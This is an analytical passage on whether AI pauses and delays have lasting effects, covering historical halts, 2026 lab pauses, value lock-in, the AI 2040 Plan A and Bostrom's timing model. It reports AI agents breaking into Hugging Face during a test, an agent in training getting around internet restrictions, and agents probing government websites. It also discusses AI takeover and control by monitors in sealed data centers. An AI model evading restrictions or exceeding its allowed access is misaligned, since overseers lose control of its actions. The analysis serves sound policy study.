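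The pause delayed research only briefly, but it left a lasting system of oversight. Although the NIH began to loosen its guidelines in the late 1970s, as the feared accidents did not happen, the guidelines and the local safety committees they required were still operating in the 2020s. It was an easy case, however, because the people who stopped wanted to start again, wrote most of the rules themselves, and had planned a meeting to decide what to do next.

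From the late 1970s, American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about 30 years, although nobody had announced a pause. After the oil shock of 1973, electricity demand grew more slowly while building costs and interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled many of the reactors they had ordered. New orders had stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which brought stricter rules and more public opposition.

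Existing plants kept running, so the United States still had people who could operate reactors, but it lost much of its ability to build them. Manufacturers of the largest components left the business, and welders, inspectors and managers with experience of nuclear construction retired. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and it took almost four years to review the application it approved in 2012.

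That application was for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Decayed skills do not explain all of the trouble, because the design was also new.

France is a better test because its government never turned against nuclear power, yet the country started no new reactor between 1991 and 2007. The one it then began, at Flamanville, was supposed to take about five years and took 17. Jean-Martin Folz, who reviewed the project in 2019, listed a widespread loss of skills among the causes of the delay. South Korea, which started building reactors in every decade from the 1970s, built four in the United Arab Emirates in eight to nine years each.

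Lifting a ban may therefore not restart an industry. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and parliament lifted the ban on new reactors in 2010, but by 2025 no company had begun to build one. Other bans have stayed in place. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. The government has never opened a permanent disposal site for this waste, so the conditional ban has in effect been indefinite.

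The length of a halt affects how much expertise survives it. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the people who know how to do a job leave each year, and nobody trains replacements.

| Length of halt | Share of experienced people left |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 94% |
| 2 years | 81% |
| 10 years | 35% |
| 30 years | 4% |

Practicing on something similar during a halt slows this loss, as it did for the biologists. Nuclear operators did not benefit in the same way, because running a reactor teaches little about building one.

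### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at AI companies have so far looked much more like the one in genetic engineering. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of this kind. According to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on August 28, so both pauses ended.

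OpenAI's next pause had no end date. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on September 20 an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites, and reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

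Like California's law, this pause ends when somebody judges that a condition has been met. But here the company judges for itself and loses money while it waits, so the pause is unlikely to last for decades. The greater danger is that it will end too soon. The September incident came 23 days after the August restart, but that does not prove the August pause was too short, because the agent may have had nothing to do with the restarted run.

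In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic explained that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice, for several weeks. It later postponed its next large training run until at least January 11, 2027. A company loses almost none of its staff or chips in a few weeks and can keep selling its existing models, so these pauses are unlikely to damage its ability to build AI.

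The companies' promises have been less durable. In 2023, Anthropic committed to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but the version of its policy that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can rewrite its own policy without asking anyone, so a voluntary pledge has little of the stickiness that Pierson describes. Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still paused some of its work.

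Governments have been postponing rules as well. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were to begin in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, which entered into force on July 27, moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

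Postponing a duty can have permanent effects even if the duty takes effect on the new date. The original act largely exempted high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If that exemption moves with the deadline, systems released during the extra 16 months could also stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies and their customers would also have more time to build their work around systems that do not comply, which would give them a reason to ask for another postponement.

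### What might outlast an AI pause

The long halt in nuclear construction was possible because electricity demand was slowing and utilities had substitutes. Demand for AI is growing fast and rivals are ready to meet it, so companies' self-imposed pauses are unlikely to become permanent. A ten-year halt that governments enforced together would carry a greater risk of becoming permanent, because laws and agencies would sustain it after the original reasons had gone.

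The loss of skills might also be smaller if only frontier training stopped, because engineers would still run, adapt and repair existing models, and much of that work resembles training new ones. But the largest training runs need people who have managed them before, and chipmakers might stop designing chips for such runs if no one was buying them. If the countries that kept the agreement lost these abilities while a country that cheated kept them, the cheater would have a large advantage when the halt ended.

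The enforcement powers could also remain after a halt ends. To police a long halt, governments would have to track chips, inspect data centers and perhaps watch individual researchers. A government with such powers could use them against its opponents or to reserve AI for itself, and Pierson's argument suggests that it would then find reasons to keep them. Emergency powers often last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every later president has renewed the emergency.

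Regulators might come to serve the companies they oversee. An agency that licensed frontier AI during a pause would deal mainly with the few companies already at the frontier. Those companies would be in the position of the 90 workers who kept their jobs. They could press for costly requirements that they already met, while the founders of future competitors would have no say. The requirements would remain after the pause, and today's leading companies could stay ahead partly because of the law. Regulatory capture could also end a pause before anyone had solved the problem that caused it.

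The same stickiness is an advantage when the rules are good. The biologists' safety committees kept reviewing experiments after the alarm that produced them had faded. An inspection agreement between the United States and China would be more valuable to both if neither could easily leave it than if either could drop it after an election, just as the monarch's subjects were better off when he could not take back his promise. A pause may be the best time to create such rules, since companies have less to lose from a restriction on work they have already stopped.

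Lawmakers can influence which parts of a pause survive by deciding what happens if nobody acts. The 1994 American ban on many semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit and ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. California's nuclear law has no such limit, so it stays in force unless its opponents win a majority to change it. A law on AI could set an expiry date for the halt and the surveillance powers while leaving inspections and safety standards in force until they are repealed. The risk is that the halt would expire even if the safety work had failed, unless a government that still wanted it won the vote again.

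## How long the differences would last

The rules and powers that a pause leaves behind might last for decades. To change the destination, they would have to last far longer, because a difference that disappears after a century or two leaves people where they would have been anyway. According to the washing-out objection, nearly every difference disappears this way. History seems to support the objection, since almost every government that ruled in the year 1000 is gone.

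People who accept the objection usually make an exception for human extinction. In his Forethought essay on lasting path dependence, MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If people died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he sees a roughly even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. That would leave this part of the universe empty only about a quarter of the time, so preventing human extinction would mostly change who lives here.

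MacAskill makes a similar point about AI. An AI that seized power would probably build a civilization of its own, so anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future must believe that its civilization would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgment about the quality of a lasting civilization while ruling out a view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. He accepts that two human futures may resemble each other far more than either resembles an AI's, but still expects human futures to differ greatly in value.

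### How fast effects fade

A difference can last even in a society that keeps changing. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines that the quality of a society's moral values moves up or down at random, one step at a time. If somebody raises it by one step today, its expected level is one step higher at every later date. An effect fades only if something makes different histories converge, as the advantages of their sites seem to have done for the bombed Japanese cities.

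Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. Tarsney tests it with a model of an action that makes the world more likely to be in some good state 1,000 years from now. The action has long-run value only if both the good state and the worse alternative would tend to persist. Its effect ends at the first event that would put the world in the same state whether or not the action was taken. A catastrophe might destroy what the action achieved, or the same improvement might have come about without it.

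Suppose that such events happen at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so the expected value of the action is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the action raises the probability of the good state, and v(t) is how much better that state is at time t. The effect fades at rate r, which discounts later years as an interest rate would. Over a very long future in which v stays constant, the total is close to p × v / r, so an effect that fades half as fast is worth twice as much.

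The same calculation applies to the earlier example, in which delaying AI by a year loses 9 units but gives a parliament time to pass a good law. The law adds 0.1 units a year, and history lasts another 10,000 years.

| Chance per year that the difference ends | Average life of the difference | Expected value of the law | Net result of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1 | −8 |
| 2% | 50 years | 5 | −4 |
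| 1% | 100 years | 10 | +1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 100 | +91 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 632 | +623 |
| None | All of history | 1,000 | +991 |

A difference can end in two ways, and their yearly chances add together. If later parliaments have a 1 percent chance of repealing the law each year, and without the delay parliament would have had a 2 percent chance of passing it each year, the difference has about a 3 percent chance of ending each year. The law is then worth only 3.3 units. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful law, with the signs reversed.

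Nobody knows which row is right, and averaging the rates would greatly understate the law's value, because the rare cases in which a difference lasts dominate the result. If the difference is equally likely to end at a rate of 10 percent or 0.01 percent a year, the law is worth about 316 units on average, whereas the midpoint of the two rates would give about 2. The delay breaks even if the slower rate has a probability of only 1.3 percent.

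Tarsney (2020) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. The working version of his paper compared spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with giving the money to people in extreme poverty. He assumed, very cautiously, that the $1 million would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by 2 in 100 trillion. If people eventually settle other stars, reducing extinction risk does more good as long as events that cancel its effect happen less than about once in 5,500 years. If people stay on Earth, those events must happen less than once in 25 million years. These thresholds depend heavily on the cautious assumptions. If the $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion and the solar system came to hold 100 times as much value as today, reducing extinction risk would do more good even with a cancelling event every 50 years and no settlement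 of other stars.

When Tarsney allowed for uncertainty about the figures, the case for spending to prevent extinction became very strong, but it could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability as low as one in a billion billion. He is uneasy about letting such tiny chances decide what to do. This worry applies much less to a delay agreed by major governments, because such a delay might change the odds of a lasting outcome by whole percentage points.

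A ten-year pause would certainly change history. The harder problem is knowing whether the changes would be for the better, because if nobody can tell, they give no reason for or against a pause. Tarsney cites Philip Tetlock's research, which found that the accuracy of expert political forecasts fell towards chance about five years out, although it stayed somewhat better than guessing. A forecast of who will govern China or the United States in 2040 is therefore weak evidence about where a delay would lead. It is easier to predict the effects of a specific achievement, such as an inspection treaty, than those of ten years of politics.

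### What lock-in means

The differences in the lower rows of the table would need some form of lock-in to last. David called a process locked in when it cannot leave its state without an outside shock. MacAskill finds this kind of definition too narrow, because rulers might be able to change a society but never want to. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run state was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.

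In the earlier example of a marble in a bowl with two hollows, David would call the marble locked in once it has come to rest. Under the newer definition, it is locked in as soon as it crosses the ridge between the hollows, even though it is still moving. A society could therefore be locked in while its laws and leaders kept changing, if the range of its possible outcomes had narrowed. MacAskill concedes that this leaves no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence, since "notably" and "much less" are matters of degree.

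Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also define a lock-in of values for the whole world. Before the lock-in, powerful people and institutions might come to hold many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. This kind of lock-in matters most here because governing values are part of the destination.

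### Goals that outlive their owners

MacAskill thinks societies have constantly changed partly because people have had limited control over the future. Rulers die, cannot choose what their successors will believe, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they die. He thinks AGI could remove all of these limits. The argument about institutions comes mainly from Finnveden and his co-authors.

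A country, alliance or company that dominated the world could try to make its constitution last forever by training an AGI to understand it, with the goal of enforcing it. Every military and police robot would be made to obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building robots that do not, and refer unclear cases to this AGI. Copies of the AGI in many places would protect it from accidents. If the working systems changed as they learned, the government could load the original copy and ask whether their decisions still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle a case before the Supreme Court.

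Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that written laws always lose some of what their authors meant, whereas software can keep complicated instructions exactly because computers can detect and correct copying errors. An engineer could also restore an AI to the views it held 30 years earlier, which nobody can do with a judge.

Perfect copies would not settle every dispute, though. Madison and Hamilton both helped write and defend the U.S. Constitution, but by 1791 they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. A preserved AGI would have a similar difficulty with situations its makers never imagined. Its rulings would be consistent, but they would still depend on how somebody described the situation to it. Exact preservation would greatly slow a constitution's drift but might not stop it.

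Lock-in does not require a single power to rule the world. A country could lock in its own institutions, and these would matter for the whole future if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also build their robots to obey a treaty, if each could verify the other's machines. Assadi gives a reason for caution about shared engineering. In a 2015 contest held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, programmers wrote inspection software that looked legitimate but approved fake warheads. The winning program could pass an object with only a very small amount of nuclear material as a real warhead.

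Death has limited the influence of even the most determined rulers. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, and within a year Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. Medicine that prevented ageing would keep rulers alive, and digital minds would not age. Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish reason to hold on to power, since they could enjoy it for much longer.

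Rulers who did die could pass on their values by designing the preferences of later generations. MacAskill expects most of the beings created after AGI to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose some of their children's preferences. A dictator would then not need secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of him. The same power could keep beliefs from changing in a free country. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older generations die and younger ones take up better ideas, and moral progress may work in a similar way. If parents in 1850 had been able to choose their children's opinions, many would have passed on their own views about slavery and the place of women.

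People who could edit their own minds might also make their beliefs permanent, choosing a religious faith or party loyalty that no evidence could change. MacAskill thinks this could become common well beyond extremists if communities pressured members to make themselves unable to hold certain opinions. Such a change can last because a person who has chosen to obey a teacher, and to want to keep obeying, will not want to undo the choice.

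These mechanisms preserve whatever exists when they become available, so their timing matters most where leaders or opinions are about to change. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin will be 87 and 88 by the end of 2040, so a delay until then would probably change who could use the technology to stay in power, unless treatments for ageing arrived first. Constitutions and widely shared moral beliefs usually change more slowly, so a delay of a year or two would seldom affect them.

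### Fewer upheavals

Lasting control also requires that nothing from outside disrupts it. New technology has often upset old arrangements, as the Industrial Revolution did. MacAskill points out that people will eventually discover nearly everything there is to discover, a condition he calls technological maturity. After that, inventions would no longer disrupt the rule of whoever held power. Very capable AI would also help rulers foresee floods, epidemics and their own mistakes.

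Competitive pressure might also end if one country gained the decisive lead that Davidson describes. Even a world dictator could later give up power or reconsider his values, so a takeover would not settle everything at once. MacAskill still counts a takeover as an event with lasting effects, because it makes permanent rule much more likely. A democratic world government could have a milder form of the same weakness, since no rival would press it to improve.

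Several powers could also last side by side if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this kind of advantage, but attackers always found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, there might be no new ways left to find, so each power could keep whatever it held at that point.

MacAskill's main example is the settlement of other stars. The distances could make star systems very easy to defend, so the first owners might hold them forever, or at least decide who received them by trade or gift. If stars were allocated first-come, first-served, they would go to whoever was strongest when settlement began, while an auction would favor whoever was richest. He thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy at close to the speed of light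 would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

A delay could change who was strongest or richest when the transition happened. It could also give governments time to agree on how to share out the stars before anyone could reach them. That agreement would have a lasting effect only if the eventual leader kept to it, which would be much easier to ensure if no country was far ahead.

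### Holding on long enough to hold on longer

A ruler could turn temporary control into permanent control by extending it in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to survive for 10 years. It uses those years to make itself secure for the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back.

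Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage. If every stage lasts ten years, its chance of surviving for 10,000 years is practically zero. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, ten stages cover 10,230 years and the government has a 35 percent chance of surviving them all, although its chance still falls towards zero as the stages continue. It has a chance of lasting forever only if the danger in each stage shrinks as well. If the danger starts at 10 percent and halves every time, that chance is 81 percent. In Tarsney's model, r would then fall towards zero instead of staying constant.

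The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to begin such a sequence, and that the American founders may turn out to have begun one. Assadi quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1787 that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

Postponing AGI would not necessarily postpone the point of no return, which is a problem for supporters of delay. The surveillance powers used to enforce a ten-year pause might also keep a government in office until it controlled AGI.

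MacAskill also argues that people would want to lock in their values. Rulers have often tried to destroy rival beliefs, sometimes successfully. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Rulers nearly always have a reason to stay in power longer if they can, since power helps with almost any aim. Even someone who loves freedom might hesitate to leave open the chance that fascists would take over later.

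He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. For example, if the future will be either very good or worthless, with even odds today, a one-third fall in variance would make the odds in 2100 about 79 to 21 in favor of one outcome or the other.

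The figure is MacAskill's judgment, and there is no record of past civilizations with AGI to check it against. It also depends on other uncertain judgments, especially that AGI will probably arrive this century and lead to explosive technological progress. Anyone who doubted the explosive progress would have to choose a much smaller figure. But the case for taking lasting effects into account doesn't depend on the exact figure, since a probability of little more than 1 percent was enough in the example of the law.

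### Stalin's copies

MacAskill asks what would have happened if Joseph Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to copy his mind into a computer, or train an AGI that closely imitated him, and had then filled the Politburo (the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee), the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks this regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsider had interfered.

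Timing would have mattered a great deal. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him before a party congress in February 1956. If the technology had arrived in 1952, it would have preserved Stalin's rule. If it had arrived just after Khrushchev's speech, it would have been in the hands of men who had repudiated much of that rule but were still dictators. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Arrival in 1922 could also have been better than in 1952, because Stalin had only just become the party's general secretary and rivals could still have stopped him.

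The case is less convincing about permanence. Stalin wanted power for himself, and each copy would presumably want it for himself too. A government of suspicious men who all believed they should be in charge might not have been stable for long, however alike they were. A ruler would do better with AIs that wanted to serve him or enforce a set of rules than with AIs that wanted his power for themselves.

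The condition about outsiders also matters a great deal. The Soviet Union had a rival with a larger economy and more nuclear weapons. Copies could have kept the party in control of the country, but they would not have made its farms or factories more productive unless they also replaced the workers. A poorer and weaker Soviet Union might have survived behind its nuclear weapons, as North Korea does, while shaping little of the world's future. Stalin's values would have become part of the world's destination only if the regime had also won the rivalry, or had kept a share of power until nobody could take that share away.

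### Whether it would take a sudden takeover

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2022), responds to an earlier book by MacAskill, but most of its objections also apply to the essay. Hanson thinks MacAskill confuses a single power imposing its values on everyone with a long competition that only the most successful values survive.

Hanson denies that immortality leads to either stable values or world domination. Firms, cities and nations can last for centuries, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it must be constantly altered to keep working as everything around it changes. Bacteria were until recently thought to be immortal, yet they compete fiercely. He concludes that a permanent takeover could happen only if a single AI improved itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world combined, which he considers unlikely.

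The examples are good evidence that long life is not enough to preserve an institution's values. They are weaker evidence against an institution that deliberately keeps its original values and checks itself against them, because no firm or nation has ever been able to do this. MacAskill's list also includes routes that need no sudden takeover, such as treaties enforced by AGI and star systems that are easy to defend. Whether AIs could keep fixed goals while learning is an open technical question, and Hanson has reasonable grounds for doubting that they could.

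If he is right, a delay would have lasting effects mainly by changing the chance of a sudden jump, or by changing who was ahead when it happened. A pause during which computing power piled up could make such a jump more likely. In a more gradual transition, many powers would keep competing and their values would keep changing, so who led in 2030 or 2040 would matter much less in the long run.

Hanson adds that a power that came to dominate the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. The differences therefore need not last forever, but this hardly helps the washing-out objection, because a difference that lasted a billion years would outweigh the losses from any delay that governments are likely to consider.

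MacAskill's book recommends a long period in which humanity stays safe and debates its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that a body strong enough to hold back competition for that long could freeze values in place. A worldwide halt to AI would need a body with some of the same powers, and the danger would depend on how far those powers went. Inspectors who could only count chips would be a much smaller threat than an authority that could stop any country from growing stronger.

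### Futures that nobody chooses

MacAskill worries about who will choose the future, but Assadi asks whether anyone will, and describes an "evolutionary future" in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked. His main example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were often worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, others had to move away, die or take up farming, so farming spread without anyone deciding that humanity should farm.

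Something similar could happen with digital minds that copy and modify themselves to work harder. The versions that competed best would multiply, and their aims might slowly become ones no one today would want. Assadi thinks modern people underrate this danger because they are rich enough to keep customs that put them at a disadvantage, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed those customs out. If growth and invention eventually slow, competition would have time to eliminate them.

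He names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, and a lasting advantage for defense. If all three fail, he thinks it is hard to see how people could avoid that future. Its probability is then at least the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that cooperation also fails, times the chance that defense also has no strong advantage. If those chances were, for example, 70, 60 and 50 percent, the result would be 21 percent. To get it below 1 percent, someone would have to be about 80 percent confident in each safeguard, even assuming the earlier ones had failed. These figures leave out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

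An evolutionary future would erase most effects of a delay. If competition rewards the same traits whoever starts ahead, the leaders, laws and beliefs of 2040 would give way to much the same successors as those of 2030. Similarly, one band's decision to put off farming for a century would have made little difference to how most people lived 5,000 years later. A delay could matter only by making one of the three safeguards more likely, for example if a treaty on AI helped rival governments learn to cooperate, and the safeguard would then have to last. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

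World government and defense that always beats offense would help prevent an evolutionary future, but they also make MacAskill's kinds of lock-in possible. Avoiding an evolutionary future therefore means accepting some risk of locking in bad values. A delay that strengthened international control of AI would increase both that protection and that risk.

### Agreement through reflection

The differences could also wash out more gently, through people changing their minds. If everyone who thought for long enough reached the same moral conclusions, it would matter less who was in power when AGI arrived, because whoever it was would end up pursuing the same things. Assadi describes three ways this might happen. Many political disagreements may be about facts, such as which policies reduce poverty, and better research could settle them. There may be moral truths that careful inquiry can discover,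 as physicists discover laws of nature. Or, even without such truths, people's own values might agree once they had thought them through. He doesn't claim that any of these is likely.

A delay would still have large effects even if convergence were likely. In the earlier comparison of two lasting states, a one-year delay was worthwhile if it raised the chance of the better one by more than 0.045 percentage points. If there is a 90 percent chance that both states would soon converge on the same values, the required increase is ten times as large, but still only 0.45 percentage points.

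Convergence also depends on rulers being willing to reflect and able to act on what they conclude. A zealot who had made his faith unshakable could do neither, and a dictator surrounded by AIs designed to agree with him would have little reason to reflect. If reflection does lead people to the same conclusions, the opinions of those in charge when AGI arrives would matter much less than whether they leave themselves and others free to change course. A delay would then have a lasting effect mainly if it changed how many irreversible decisions they made, for instance by giving legislatures time to forbid AI systems whose goals nobody is allowed to revise.

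## Whether a later transition would be better or worse

People who expect a delay to have lasting effects disagree about whether those effects would be good. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* gives the most detailed argument for a later transition, describing year by year how governments could use a decade. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing gives the most detailed argument for an earlier one.

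### How Plan A would use ten years

Plan A predicts that the present course leads to an intelligence explosion around 2030. Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Rodriguez and Cox that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. He thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. His co-author Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that they want development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

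Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the deal on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The deal is designed so neither government has to trust the other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the United States and China could require these firms to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors would trace older chips through sales records, and the authors estimate that they would find 98.5 percent of them. All these chips would go into data centers that the other country could inspect. Companies would keep training and selling models, up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together.

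In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop raising the ceiling once AI matches the best human experts. The AIs then spend years on alignment research inside sealed data centers. The connections out of these centers are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior. Researchers deliberately build some misaligned models to study their behavior. Meanwhile, other AIs transform the economy, and the dividend paid to every American rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

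Around 2040, people who are confident that the AIs are aligned give them the final say over dangerous matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. An aligned AI could then refuse a launch order from someone attempting a coup. The AIs build superintelligence only after this, and Alexander thinks people should let them take until 2100 if they need to.

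The paper gives reasons for not wanting the delay to last much longer before that point. China or the United States might have hidden the missing 1.5 percent of chips, and according to the paper's calculations, a secret project on that scale would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous model. Arms agreements often fail, too. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the American-Russian treaty New START, which Russia suspended in 2023.

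According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* gives its deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and only one such deal in five would last 25 years.

Kokotajlo wants the deal to be reversible. If it failed, governments would destroy the data centers built since it began, so that a renewed race would start with roughly the computing power that existed before. But researchers would still remember what they had learned, and the promise to destroy the machines would become harder to keep as the plan succeeded, because by the late 2030s most of the economy would depend on them.

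Slowing the burst of progress itself is a separate benefit. If MacAskill and Moorhouse's century's worth of change took 20 years instead of ten, people would have twice as long to make each decision.

In September 2026, Amodei asked for much less, an extra year or two. That is still longer than the American lead of about seven months, and he says democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, so the delay would need China's cooperation. He also expects much more from a short delay than Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year, and that even ten years would probably not be enough if humans did all the research.

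### Objections to Plan A

Many critics doubt the economics. Pethokoukis's *Superintelligence soon* (2026) finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one, and suggests that one absurd premise justifies dismissing a whole scenario. The AI Futures Project expects world output to grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labor, about half of what goes into production, but output rises by only 19 percent in total because the work AI cannot do limits growth.

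The two figures rest on different assumptions, since Plan A has robots doing physical work as well. The need for a slowdown also doesn't depend on 200-fold growth, because an AI could be dangerous in an economy growing at an ordinary rate. But if progress turned out to be slow, the plan would have drawbacks and few benefits. Alexander says he would then be wrong about everything and the plan would hardly matter. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that slowing AI would then delay useful inventions for no reason. That is true of any ceiling low enough to stop ordinary products. A ban on intelligence explosions alone would do much less harm in a world where none was coming.

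Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change that the policy requires. The scenario does assume that America makes wise choices, although it is meant to show every other country behaving realistically. In a comment on the scenario, one reader argued that a deal with China would be incompatible with private ownership of the AI companies. The reader doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and thought the scenario should have addressed a government takeover.

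*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposal, focuses on how governments would settle disputes. In the proposal's scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning after release. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban. The critic points out that agreements are normally meant to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. Each country could also wreck the other's AI industry, though it would lose its own, and a government might do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

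One author replied that the plan would still improve on the present and invited the critic to propose better rules. This reply addresses how the plan compares with today, but not the worry that governments would refuse to sign. The critic also doubts that China, which leads in batteries, robots and electricity, would think it needed such an intrusive deal. The author conceded that the case is weaker if China catches up, though the United States might then want the deal more.

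The critic's last objection is that governments could read most of what passed through AI systems, in a world where AI did nearly all the work. By the critic's account, the plan fully guarantees users' privacy on computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but not on up to 100 billion, a million times as many. The author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that governments and companies would have even more power to spy on people if the race continued. The reply is plausible, but it doesn't explain what would stop a government from keeping the inspections and dropping the privacy rules.

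### Why Bostrom would go sooner

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone instead, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

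He then allows people to wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate (1 in 40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), p the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

p × r + p × m₀ > m₀ − m₁

The right-hand side is the loss from waiting, since people keep dying at the old rate when they could have had the new one. The first term on the left is the fall in risk. The second term is there because someone who would have died in a failed launch loses nothing by dying naturally first.

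The wait should therefore end when the risk p falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), however high it was at the start. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for several cases and the risk at which the wait should end under the formula.

| Fall in risk per year | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which waiting ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
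| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits generally come from high risks that fall at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very fast, people soon get most of the benefit of waiting, and if it hardly falls, there is little to wait for. A two-year delay, like the one Amodei wants, is about right in some cases and too long or too short in others. If the risk started at 20 percent and halved every year, the delay would raise average remaining life from 1,120 to 1,267 years. If the risk fell by only 10 percent a year, the average would drop to 1,118.

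The best wait also depends on other assumptions. For a risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, it rises from zero to 29 years if people discount the future by 3 percent a year. It returns to zero if life after the transition is also twice as good. If people also value each extra year of life slightly less than the one before, it rises to 4.4 years.

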